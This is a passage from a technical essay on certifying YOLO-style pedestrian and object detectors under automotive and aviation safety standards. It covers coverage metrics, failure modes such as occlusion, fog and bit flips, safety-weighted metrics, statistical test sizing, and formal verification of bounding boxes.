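Part 6 expects testers to derive unit tests from the requirements, from classes of inputs that the software should handle alike, from boundary values and from guesses about likely errors. For the braking function, speeds from 30 to 50 km/h might form one class, and the threshold supplies the boundary values. A person would group pedestrians in dark coats into one class, but the network may not handle them all alike, and nobody knows where the boundary of "pedestrian" lies. Guessing likely errors works better. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, mention a catalogue of 1,470 hazards for computer vision, which testers could use to choose difficult images.

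Failed tests are a more serious problem. Salay and Czarnecki read Part 6 as requiring developers to assess every failure carefully at every ASIL, because programmers can eliminate all software errors on known inputs. For hardware, a very low failure rate is acceptable because random failures are unavoidable. A detector with a recall of 0.80 on 100 test pedestrians misses 20 of them, and its developers have no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining may fix some of these failures and introduce others.

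Several other tests work well for a detector. A convolutional network does the same number of multiplications whatever the image shows, so engineers can measure its running time more easily than that of many conventional programs. Only steps such as NMS take longer when there are more boxes. Testers can inject faults by changing weights at random. Salay and Czarnecki rule out back-to-back tests, which compare a design model with the code made from it. That seems too strict, because engineers often convert a trained network into another format for the car's chip and can run both versions on the same images.

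Integration testing is also largely unaffected, since the detector exchanges data with the camera and the braking software like any other unit. Part 6 calls for a test environment that closely resembles the real one. Salay and Czarnecki consider this more important for learned components, because a network may have adapted to details of its training images, such as the angle of the camera.

### Full coverage from one photograph

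Testers must also measure structural coverage, to find code that no test has reached. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they produce. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Suppose the braking function brakes only if the obstacle is too close and the driver is not already braking. Full MC/DC takes three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. If nobody tests the function while the driver is braking, the coverage report shows that this case is missing.

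The code that runs a detector consists mostly of loops that add up weighted inputs for every layer, filter and position. In the original YOLO, a branch multiplies the sum by 0.1 if it is negative. For a layer with 512 maps of 26 by 26 cells, the program reaches this branch 346,112 times per image. Almost any photograph produces both positive and negative sums, so the program takes both paths.

After the last layer, the code drops boxes with low scores. NMS then deletes a box if it has the same class as a higher-scoring box and their IoU exceeds the limit. One photograph of a motorcyclist riding between two pedestrians on opposite pavements can give full statement, branch and MC/DC coverage of this code, even if the detector misses a third pedestrian in it. Duplicate boxes for one pedestrian meet both of NMS's conditions, the two pedestrians have the same class but do not overlap, and the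 rider and the motorcycle overlap heavily but have different classes. Scrambling the weights in the middle layers would leave the coverage of those layers' code at 100%. In versions of YOLO that use the smooth SiLU activation, the code for these layers needs no branch for the activation.

### Neuron coverage

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs executed all the code but activated no more than about a third of the neurons. Even 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

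Neuron coverage is therefore harder to satisfy than code coverage, but even full neuron coverage would prove little. The ten-tent network described earlier has 20 units, and its graph has 1,024 linear pieces. At x = 2/3, the first tent outputs 2 − 4/3 = 2/3, so every later tent receives and outputs the same value. All 20 units are positive at this input, so it achieves full neuron coverage by itself while testing only one of the 1,024 pieces.

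Researchers responded with finer measures. One divides the range of values that each neuron took during training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts values outside that range. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and Kroening, 2018) adapts MC/DC to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. In one version, tests must show that a change of sign in the first neuron can independently change the sign of the second. The 512-filter convolutional layer counted earlier has about 797 million such pairs, one for each multiplication.

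All these measures are useful only if tests with higher coverage find more faults, and several experiments have cast doubt on that. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared 100 networks and found that improving coverage did not help make them more robust. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that test suites with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects and that their images were less natural. *NCCR* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Images of the same class activate much the same neurons, and images of different classes activate different ones, so coverage depends heavily on which classes the test set contains.

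The most relevant experiment used YOLOv3 to find people in crowded scenes. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes a search that found several thousand altered images on which the detector performed much worse. Retraining on those images helped, but requiring the images to increase neuron coverage as well brought no demonstrable benefit.

The main defence of coverage comes from two papers. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) used a wider range of networks and criteria and reached some positive conclusions, in particular that structural measures complement measures based on how unusual the inputs are. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives coverage limited support. It confirmed that coverage-guided searches were less effective than searches that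 use the network's gradients to find damaging changes. But retraining on the gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided search had found, so the two seem to find different defects.

The other, more practical reply is that coverage measures resembling familiar ones may enter certification procedures more easily. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that measures six kinds of coverage. However, a measure's resemblance to a familiar one is not evidence that it finds faults. An engineer could reasonably use neuron coverage to look for gaps in a test set, but a high value does not show that the testing was sufficient.

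### IEC 61508 and DO-178C

IEC 61508, from which ISO derived ISO 26262, also grades software methods by integrity level, so a detector faces much the same problems. Radlak and colleagues add that IEC 61508 explicitly recommends against artificial intelligence. Their claim is broader than the entry in the standard's table, which marks AI for "fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 to 4. Developers may still use a method marked this way if they justify it. The entry was clearly not written for pedestrian detectors, but an assessor may well cite it.

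DO-178C, the main guidance for software in aircraft, puts more weight on traceability. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain that developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and their results. The links must also work in reverse, to show that all the code has a purpose. Durand and colleagues argue that learned parameters break these links, partly because there are so many of them and nobody can interpret the intermediate layers. The parameters also come from data rather than from physics or requirements, so the data would need tracing too.

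The severity of a failure determines how strict the process must be, with level A, the strictest, for catastrophic failures. In an illustrative analysis, Durand and colleagues assign a wrong pitch angle to level A, with a permitted probability of one in a billion per approach, and failure to detect the runway to level C, with one in 10,000. DO-178C requires MC/DC at level A but only statement coverage at level C. A runway detector could reach statement coverage with a single image, but that would not satisfy an aviation authority, because the coverage has to come from tests based on requirements, and the requirements would again be incomplete.

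Durand and colleagues propose treating the model as a black box and estimating its probability of failure over the whole ODD, much as engineers qualify hardware. This would avoid the tracing problem, but it would replace the central idea of DO-178C instead of satisfying it.

### Counting the methods that still apply

In 2017, Salay and his co-authors tried to measure how badly machine learning fits Part 6. They counted 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual units, and sorted the 34 into three groups. Analysis of boundary values, for example, applies unchanged because it does not depend on how a unit works inside. A walk-through needs adapting because nobody can read a neural network. The ban on reusing variable names does not apply. About 40% of the unit techniques, or roughly 14, fell into this last group. Many of the highly recommended techniques that still applied unchanged were for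 the lower ASILs. They attributed much of the mismatch to Part 6's bias towards languages such as C, which would also cause trouble for programs in other mature programming styles.

The 2018 report counts 83 methods, eight more than the earlier count, which apparently omitted the eight topics for coding guidelines. Salay and Czarnecki asked which methods still apply without a specification, and which still apply if nobody can read the implementation. They gave a method one point if Part 6 recommends it and two if Part 6 highly recommends it, calculated the share of points held by methods that still apply, and averaged this share over the four ASILs. For example, if one method is recommended and two are highly recommended, losing a highly recommended one would leave three points out of five, or 0.6.

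| Situation | Verification methods that survive | Testing methods that survive |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A detector lacks both a complete specification and a readable implementation, and the report gives no score for that combination. But any method that works despite both problems must also work despite each one alone, so a detector without any specification could score at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. A partial specification would improve these scores. The table suggests that opacity mainly hinders review, while the missing specification hinders both review and testing.

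These figures are out of date, because both analyses assess the 2011 edition and the current baseline is the second edition of 2018, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). They also depend on a few researchers' judgement of which methods "apply". Radlak and colleagues summarise the 2017 results more favourably, reporting that 70% of the highly recommended unit techniques are usable directly or after adaptation. But they rightly object that nobody had assessed how well those techniques would find the new kinds of fault. For example, a requirements-based test of a detector counts as applicable even if the requirements cover very little.

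Radlak and colleagues argue that work on a learned component should begin with an analysis of the whole vehicle function, before Part 6 of ISO 26262 applies, and they assign tasks such as specifying the dataset to the standard's existing documents. They also report that Kuwajima and colleagues ranked missing requirements and lack of robustness above lack of interpretability as causes of poor quality. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and concluded that no certification method for machine-learning software yet existed. ISO/PAS 8800 has since adapted ISO 26262 for AI.

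### Obstacles that have little to do with learning

Some of a detector's problems with the standards are ordinary software problems, which developers can solve with enough time and money. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports a check of YOLO's source code with a commercial analysis tool and against the mandatory rules of MISRA, a set of C coding rules common in the car industry. The check found a possible division by zero in the training code, which a programmer can correct in minutes. Python code was harder to check because it lacked comparable analysis tools at the time, and Bloomfield and colleagues advised organisations to consider rewriting safety-critical Python code in a language that tools can verify.

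Research code is often far from what a car maker could use. In *From Leaderboard to Deployment*, Camara, Adams and Givigi (2026) ran automatic checks on 178 code repositories for 3D object detectors. Only 13 were free of both critical errors and severe security problems. In 144, the program loaded parameter files in a way that could execute malicious instructions hidden in them. In 69, the code silently ignored some errors, so a detector might fail to load its trained parameters and carry on without them. Popular repositories were no better. Standard tools found all these problems, so developers could find and fix them too.

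The libraries that run networks on graphics processors (GPUs) would take more work to bring into compliance with ISO 26262. In *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262*, Tabani and colleagues examined Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and noted that much automated driving software was written for the mainstream market. In Camara and colleagues' summary, the gaps in compliance are particularly large in modules that depend on GPU libraries for deep learning. However, a supplier could write its own library to ISO 26262, because a convolutional detector needs only a few kinds of operation.

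Qualifying training tools is partly a problem shared with ordinary software and partly a result of learning. Under ISO 26262, developers must assess whether a faulty tool could introduce an error into the product and how likely they would be to notice. If a compiler mistranslates the braking formula, a test at 18.9 metres will probably fail. If a training tool misplaces the labelled boxes in one image out of 50, the detector may become only slightly less accurate, and nobody knows exactly how accurate it should have been. Durand and colleagues would trace only the finished model and the test images reserved for certification. Faults in the training software would then matter only through their effect on the model, which the tests would have to reveal.

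## How do detectors fail, and how much testing would reveal it?

When reviewers can't interpret a detector's parameters or trace them to requirements, the safety argument relies heavily on tests of the finished model. How much those tests reveal depends on how detectors fail. Errors can come from an ordinary but difficult scene, a pattern designed to deceive the network, or a fault in the computer that runs it.

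### Parcels, walls and darkness

Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, tested how well a small YOLO model detects pedestrians partly hidden by things they carry or walk behind. They trained it on part of KITTI, a collection of 7,481 labelled street photographs. In the test images, they pasted either a cardboard box over the pedestrians' upper bodies, as if they were carrying it, or a brick wall over their legs. They also tested the images without colour, both with and without the box. They counted a detection as lost if its confidence score dropped by more than 0.5 or the detector returned nothing.

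| Test images | Average precision for pedestrians | Images with a lost detection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.874 | – |
| Wall over the legs | 0.817 | 1.0% |
| No colour | 0.814 | 14.3% |
| Box over the upper body | 0.791 | 8.3% |
| Box and no colour | 0.784 | 26.8% |

Hiding the head and shoulders harmed detection far more than hiding the legs did. Average precision was almost the same with the wall as with the colour removed, yet the detector lost detections in fourteen times as many images without colour as images with the wall. It also missed one pedestrian in an original photograph but found the same person after the researchers added the box.

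Real darkness has a larger effect than pasted objects, which are artificial. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K driving dataset, then tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from another driving dataset, ACDC. The table gives their results for YOLO11m, a medium-sized YOLO11 model, at an IoU level of 0.5. The mAP covers cars, buses, trucks and people.

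| Conditions | mAP | Average precision for people | Recall for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Fog | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Snow | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Rain | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Night | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

At night the detector missed nearly two thirds of the people. Its precision for people hardly changed (0.75 by day and 0.74 at night), and its confidence scores still closely matched the share of boxes that were correct. Neither measure accounts for missed people, because a missed person has no box. Monitoring only the confidence of detections would therefore have given little sign of the failure.

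The experiment does not isolate the effect of weather. The clear images come from BDD100K and the rest from ACDC, so the streets and cameras also differed. That may be why mAP was slightly higher in fog than in clear weather. Mahin and colleagues also used a single random seed.

Fog can be far more damaging than their results suggest. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a YOLOv5 drone detector's mAP fell from 0.956 to 0.048 in the heaviest simulated fog. A drone usually appears against a uniform background, and fog removes what little contrast there is. Training on foggy images raised the score in moderate fog from 0.229 to 0.829, so developers can repair a weakness once they know about it. But the two studies suggest that the effect of fog on one detection task is a poor guide to its effect on another.

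### Patterns designed to deceive

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network give a wrong output. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, consider physical adversarial examples more worrying for cars than altered pixels. An attacker needs access to the car's computer to change the pixels, but a sticker on a roadside object reaches the network through the camera and can affect every car that passes.

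To test for this, developers must first decide what the attacker can do, for example how large the sticker may be and where it may go. Willers and colleagues at Bosch found no standard set of assumptions about attackers. They also found that several published defences had looked good at first but later failed against new attacks. In 2020 they considered only two approaches effective to some degree: training on the most damaging examples that developers can find, and proving limits on the network's output.

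Random test driving provides almost no evidence about deliberate attacks, because the failure rate it measures depends on how often each situation arises by chance, and an attacker chooses the situation. A detector that recognizes ordinary pedestrians in a million encounters could still miss every pedestrian beside a pattern designed to fool that particular network.

### A single flipped bit

During development, a detector's computer typically stores each parameter as 32 bits. A cosmic particle or an electrical leak can flip one of these bits. Eight of them hold the exponent, which sets the number's magnitude, and flipping the highest of the eight turns a parameter of 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10³⁶. Flipping one of the 23 bits that hold the number's digits changes its value much less.

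In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) deliberately flipped bits in two single-shot detectors, YOLOv3 and RetinaNet, and in Faster R-CNN. They used 1,000 images from each of several datasets and injected 50,000 random single-bit flips, treating weights and intermediate values separately. For each image, they compared the detector's output with and without the fault. Their main metric is the share of images in which the number of false boxes or missed objects changes without warning. A second metric counts the images in which the fault produces an infinite or undefined number, which software can detect.

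Most bit flips were harmless. Faults in intermediate values silently corrupted the detections in 0.4% to 1.8% of images, and faults in weights did so in 1.5% to 4.2%. When a weight fault corrupted the detections, the damage was often severe. YOLOv3 on KITTI produced an average of 59 additional false boxes per affected image, covering 81% of the picture, and lost 22% of its correct detections. Faster R-CNN produced no additional false boxes but lost 30% of its correct detections.

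Those faults lasted for one image. Qutub and colleagues also simulated memory bits permanently stuck at 1, using YOLOv3 and a 126-frame driving video. They looked for false objects that persisted for at least 10 of 15 consecutive frames, or about half a second. Stuck bits produced these persistent false objects with a probability of 1.8% for intermediate values and 3% for weights. Those from weight faults filled more than 83% of the image on average.

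Bit flips are the kind of failure that established functional safety handles best. Error-correcting memory can repair many of them, although manufacturers often protect only selected parts of the memory to save money. A check for absurdly large numbers would probably catch many of the remaining harmful flips, since nearly all of those affect the high exponent bits. Neither measure helps with a functional insufficiency, such as missing a pedestrian carrying a parcel.

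### Why mean average precision is a poor safety measure

Qutub and colleagues also found that average precision can exaggerate or conceal the effects of bit flips. For YOLOv3 on KITTI, weight faults reduced average precision from 89.4% to 34.4%, although in one example with the same model and dataset they corrupted only 3.2% of the images. For Faster R-CNN on KITTI, faults in intermediate values changed average precision by less than 0.1%, even though 0.7% of the images lost more than 30% of their correct detections.

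Average precision depends on how the boxes from all images rank by confidence. Suppose a detector finds all ten pedestrians in a test set, with scores from 0.5 to 0.9, and returns no false boxes. Its average precision is 1. If one faulty image adds ten false boxes with scores of 0.99, they rank first and average precision drops to 0.5. If the false boxes score 0.3 instead, they rank last and average precision stays at 1, even if the car's confidence threshold is 0.25 and it brakes for all ten.

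Mean average precision (mAP) can also distort results because it weights every class equally, however few objects the class contains. In the study by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m's mAP was 54% lower on night images than on clear images. Average precision fell by 91% for trucks and 35% for people, but the night images contained only 22 trucks, compared with 829 people. Weighting each class by its number of objects at night would reduce the overall fall to about 26%.

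The effect of a missed detection on safety also depends on distance. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss almost certainly has no effect on safety, but common metrics count it the same as missing a person directly in front of the car. These metrics also ignore the order of frames, so shuffling a test video would leave the detector's mAP unchanged. Order matters because tracking software, which follows objects from one frame to the next, can bridge a single missed frame but not a long series of them.

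### Weighting errors by danger

One remedy is to give dangerous objects more weight. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) assigns each object a score based on its distance, whether it is on a collision course and how soon the collision would happen. A safety-weighted version of recall uses these scores as weights. Suppose a scene contains one nearby pedestrian with a weight of 0.9 and four distant ones with weights of 0.1 each. A detector that misses only the nearby pedestrian has an ordinary recall of 0.8, but a weighted recall of 0.4/1.3, or 0.31. If it misses one distant pedestrian instead, ordinary recall is still 0.8, but weighted recall is 0.92.

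*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) takes a similar approach, using formulas for safe driving distances to decide which objects matter. It also considers how long the detector takes to find them. The metric works for image-based detectors such as YOLO, but a good score does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

Other metrics assess the position of the box. Two boxes can have the same IoU when one places an obstacle a metre too close and the other a metre too far away, but the second error is worse for a car about to brake. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) therefore checks whether the predicted box covers the side of the object that faces the car. It compares this metric with collision rates in closed-loop simulation, where the simulated car reacts to its detector's output. The comparison is useful because a safety metric is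 only a guess about which errors cause accidents.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express the danger in physical units. They rate a missed object by the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. For an obstacle that is standing still, the required deceleration is

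a = v² / (2(R − v·t)),

where v is the car's speed, R the distance and t the delay before braking starts. At 50 km/h, with the half-second delay assumed earlier, the car needs 2.9 m/s² if 40 metres remain, 5.3 m/s² at 25 metres and the full 8 m/s² at 19 metres. They rate a false object by the speed the car would lose for no reason, which is the average braking multiplied by how long the object persists. One phantom about 20 metres ahead lasted for 19 seconds and would have cost the car 26 km/h.

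Kaul and colleagues evaluated three detectors that use laser scanners, one of which also uses cameras, so their figures do not describe YOLO. On one dataset, counting phantom cars would have wrongly ranked the AB3DMOT system above CenterPoint. AB3DMOT produced fewer of them (36,239 against 40,172), but they would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking.

Across all the tests, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues had chosen for a critical error. Not all errors above the thresholds were dangerous. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars rated as critical were outside the detecting car's path, and were rated that way because the calculation ignored lanes and road edges. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their metrics for finding failures worth examining, not for certification. Adding a lane map would help with cars but less with pedestrians, who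 can step off the pavement at any moment. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a metric that accounts for this uncertainty.

### Three million clean encounters

Suppose testers have a good definition of failure and count encounters in which a pedestrian enters the car's path. In each encounter, the detector either finds the person in time or fails. If the failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n encounters without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

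To show a failure rate below one in a million, testers need about three million encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million in total. At ten encounters per car per hour, 100 cars driving eight hours a day would take just over a year to reach three million. If the detector is retrained, the testers would in principle have to start again. The result also holds only for the mix of places, light and weather in the test, so three million encounters in sunshine provide no statistical evidence about performance at night.

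Even modest targets require more data than developers usually collect. Durand and colleagues allow their runway detector to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches. Demonstrating that rate would take 30,000 approaches without a miss, but the real images they reserved for certification came from nine flights. Nine approaches without a miss would only show that the failure rate is below about 28%. (This figure comes from an exact calculation, because the 3/n rule is inaccurate for so few approaches.) Durand and colleagues estimate the failure rate in simulation instead of from these flights.

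### Sixty frames are not sixty tests

The nine flights supplied 3,488 images, but neighbouring images show the same runway in the same light, so the detector tends to succeed or fail on them together. The images therefore can't be counted as independent tests in the formula, which would otherwise give an upper limit of 0.09% per image with no failures.

Suppose a pedestrian is visible for 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames per second, and the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in any given frame. The probability that it misses the person in all 60 frames varies enormously across the four assumptions in the table, each of which is consistent with that 1% miss rate.

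| How misses are related | Probability of missing all 60 frames |
|---|---|
| Every frame is independent | 10⁻¹²⁰ |
| After a miss, the next frame is also a miss 90% of the time | 0.002% |
| Half the misses come from people the detector never finds | about 0.5% |
| The detector misses a person in every frame or in none | 1% |

Testers cannot tell from the per-frame miss rate which row applies. The real case is probably far from the first row, because conditions that cause a miss, such as a pedestrian wearing a grey coat at dusk, usually persist into the next frame. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) points out that standard tracking methods assume independent errors, while real detections at nearby times are highly correlated.

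Kaul and colleagues found that a detector using laser and camera data failed to place a box within 2 metres of a car ahead for 160 consecutive frames, or about 16 seconds. The same detector detected 56% of cars in that dataset. If its errors had been independent, the probability of 160 misses in a row would have been about 10⁻⁵⁷.

A safety argument therefore has to link errors in single frames to dangerous sequences of errors. In one example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. At a 1% miss rate, fourteen misses in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁸ if they are independent and 1% if they are fully correlated. *The missing link* (2021) calls for an explicit formula for an upper limit on the probability of a hazardous sequence, given the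 probabilities of its single-frame errors. The formula may differ between conditions, since misses may be more persistent in fog than in sunshine. Engineers need recordings of whole encounters to find it.

The same correlation reduces the value of large test sets. Three million frames are only 28 hours of video at 30 frames per second. If each encounter lasts 60 frames, the video contains 50,000 encounters, and a test with no failures would show a failure rate below 6 in 100,000 per encounter, not one in a million. Even the encounters may not be independent if the testers filmed them on the same street on the same afternoon. Willers and colleagues suggest collecting test data on different days and in different places from the training data, and never splitting one video between the two.

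### Why hardware targets do not transfer

Safety standards set numerical targets for random hardware failures, usually per hour of operation. Applying an hourly target to a detector's errors requires specifying where the car drives, because that affects how often it meets pedestrians. Suppose the target is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. If a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every ten hours, the detector can fail in at most one encounter out of 10 million. If the car meets ten an hour in a city centre, the detector can fail in at most one out of a billion.

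Hardware faults and detector errors also have different causes. A memory cell breaks regardless of the scene, and an identical cell in another car will probably keep working. A detector's error depends on the scene, so every car with the same network will make the same error if it receives the same image. Engineers often protect against random faults by installing two identical chips and comparing their outputs. This would catch many of the bit flips described above, but two copies of a network would both miss the person with the parcel. Hardware targets suit the computer that runs the detector, but for the detector's own errors, developers have to derive a target from the hazard and then show how the errors depend on the conditions.

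### Simulation and targeted tests

Targeted testing needs fewer encounters than random driving because it concentrates on difficult conditions. Suppose 1% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen on dark, wet roads. Testers who arrange 30,000 such encounters without a failure can claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 in these conditions. Since these conditions make up 1% of encounters, they add at most one in a million to the overall failure rate. Random driving would take three million encounters to include 30,000 on dark, wet roads. However, the calculation depends on the 1% figure being right, and the other 99% of encounters still need separate evidence.

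Simulation makes it much cheaper to arrange such cases, and safer when the case involves a child running into the road. Durand and colleagues choose the cases with an algorithm called Bayesian safety validation. In their example, each approach is described by its distance to the runway and angle of descent, and a probability distribution gives how often each value occurs. The algorithm runs the detector on simulated approaches, picking those that help most to locate the boundary between success and failure. It then fits a simple statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results to predict the outcome for untested combinations. Adding up the predicted failures, weighted by how often their conditions occur, gives an estimate of the overall failure rate.

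After 33 rounds, the estimate was 5.8 in 1,000, or 58 times the permitted rate. Durand and colleagues had stopped the algorithm early to show what a developer could do after missing the target. One option was to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performed well. The detector was a two-stage model, but the method would work equally well with YOLO because it uses only the detector's inputs and outputs.

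The efficiency comes from assumptions that 30,000 real approaches would not need. The surrogate has to be accurate between the tested points, the assumed distributions have to match real operations, and the chosen quantities have to include everything that affects detection. Durand and colleagues used only two quantities, distance and angle, so that they could plot the results. Their model would not show failures caused by wet asphalt or the shadow of a cloud.

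Above all, the detector has to respond to simulated images as it does to real ones. Willers and colleagues warn that images that look realistic to people can still differ from photographs in their pixel values enough to make the results meaningless. The occlusion experiment by Henriksson and colleagues hints at this problem. They trained a second network to find only the lower halves of pedestrians. Pasting a box over the upper half reduced its average precision from 0.845 to 0.787, although the box lay outside the area the network had to find. The network may have been using the upper body as a clue, or the box's unnatural appearance may have affected its detections. Real photographs of people carrying parcels could help show which. Durand and colleagues likewise want flight tests to confirm the simulator's results.

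Targeted tests also cover only weaknesses that somebody has thought of. According to Willers and colleagues, developers can discover the others only by chance, in randomly collected field data. They caution against adding hard cases to the random test set, because the set would then no longer reflect how often such cases occur. Testers can keep the hard cases in a separate set or, as Durand and colleagues propose, weight them by how likely they are in operation.

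## What can be formally proved about a detector?

A formal proof can cover every image in a defined set, whereas a test shows only what a detector does with one image. The set usually consists of all versions of one photograph in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount, ε. If the proof succeeds, no image in the set can make the detector fail. A search that finds no adversarial examples can't establish this, because a better search might still find one.

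### Bounding a network with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network calculates a raw score s from a single input x, which stands for a change in brightness between −1 and 1:

s = 0.6 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x).

The developers want to prove that s is always above 0.5. Testing a thousand values of x wouldn't prove it, because s could fall to 0.5 or below between two of them.

Bound propagation instead calculates guaranteed limits for each layer from the limits of the previous layer. The simplest version uses intervals. Since x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.5, and the second's lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the score s is therefore 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −0.4, and the proof fails. But s never gets that low. The calculation treats the two outputs as independent, so it combines a first output of 0, which requires x to be −0.5 or less, with a second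 output of 1, which requires x to be 1.

Linear bound propagation gives a tighter result by keeping x in the formulas. The second neuron's output is at most (x + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the range, and the first neuron's output is at least (x + 0.5)/2. When the program subtracts the upper limit from the lower one, x cancels and leaves s ≥ 0.6 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.35. The line x + 0.5 is also a valid lower limit for the first neuron, but it only gives s ≥ 0.1. Some tools therefore search for the slopes that give the tightest bound, though in this example no slope gets it above 0.35.

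Branch-and-bound completes the proof by splitting the problem into cases. If x is 0 or less, the second neuron outputs 0, so s is at least 0.6. If x is 0 or more, both neurons pass on their inputs unchanged, x cancels, and s is 1.1. The score therefore never falls below 0.6. If either case had remained unproved, the program would have split it again.

Every neuron whose input could be either positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons can produce about a million. Neurons whose input bounds lie entirely on one side of zero need no split, so tight bounds save a lot of work. Most tools look for a counterexample first, to avoid trying to prove something false. A run can end with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. After a timeout, the developers still don't know whether the property holds.

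### Why boxes are harder than classes

To prove that an image classifier is stable, a tool has to show that the score of the correct class stays above every other score. Each comparison is a subtraction, which linear bounds handle well. For a detector such as YOLOv2, which outputs 845 boxes with 25 numbers each, a useful property has to describe the boxes that remain after filtering.

A detector can lose a pedestrian when the confidence score falls below the threshold, the box drifts away from the person, or NMS deletes the box because of a higher-scoring neighbour. NMS is particularly difficult for bound propagation because its result depends on which score is higher. Suppose the bounds put one box's score between 0.70 and 0.80 and an overlapping box's score between 0.75 and 0.85. Either box could score higher, so the tool has to check both orders. If the bounds on their IoU also include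 the NMS threshold, it has to check the case where both boxes survive. With dozens of candidate boxes around each person, the number of cases grows quickly. Versions of YOLO that run without NMS may be easier to verify, although their smooth activations and other components also make verification difficult.

Bounding how far the predicted box can drift is a separate problem. Bound propagation can give an interval for each of the box's four coordinates, but developers want a guarantee about its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification for Object Detection* that IoU is not convex, concave or piecewise linear, so the usual methods don't handle it well.

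### Two ways to bound the IoU

Suppose the true box has its lower left corner at (0, 0) and its upper right corner at (10, 10). The detector predicts this box exactly on the original image, and bound propagation shows that noise can move each predicted edge by at most 1. Developers want to know whether the IoU stays above 0.5.

The obvious method is to apply interval arithmetic to each step of the IoU formula. The predicted box's width and height are each between 8 and 12, so its area is between 64 and 144. Its overlap with the true box is between 8 and 10 in each direction, so the overlap's area is between 64 and 100. The union is the sum of the two boxes' areas minus the overlap, which is at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180. The lower bound on the IoU is therefore 64/180, or about 0.36, and the proof fails.

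No real box has an IoU that low, because the overlap is 64 only if all four edges move inwards, and the predicted area is 144 only if they all move outwards. The same mistake makes the upper bound 100/64, or 1.56, although IoU can't exceed 1.

Cohen and colleagues found a way around this. From the derivatives of the IoU, they show that moving any one edge of the predicted box towards the corresponding true edge increases the IoU, wherever the other edges are. Moving it away reduces the IoU, so the worst box must have every edge at one end of its interval. That leaves 16 boxes to check, which symmetry reduces to six kinds:

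| Predicted box | Area | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edges 1 too far in | 64 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 8 wide, 10 high, shifted up by 1 | 80 | 72 | 108 | 0.67 |
| 10 by 10, shifted by 1 in both directions | 100 | 81 | 119 | 0.68 |
| 8 wide, 12 high | 96 | 80 | 116 | 0.69 |
| 12 wide, 10 high, shifted up by 1 | 120 | 90 | 130 | 0.69 |
| All edges 1 too far out | 144 | 100 | 144 | 0.69 |

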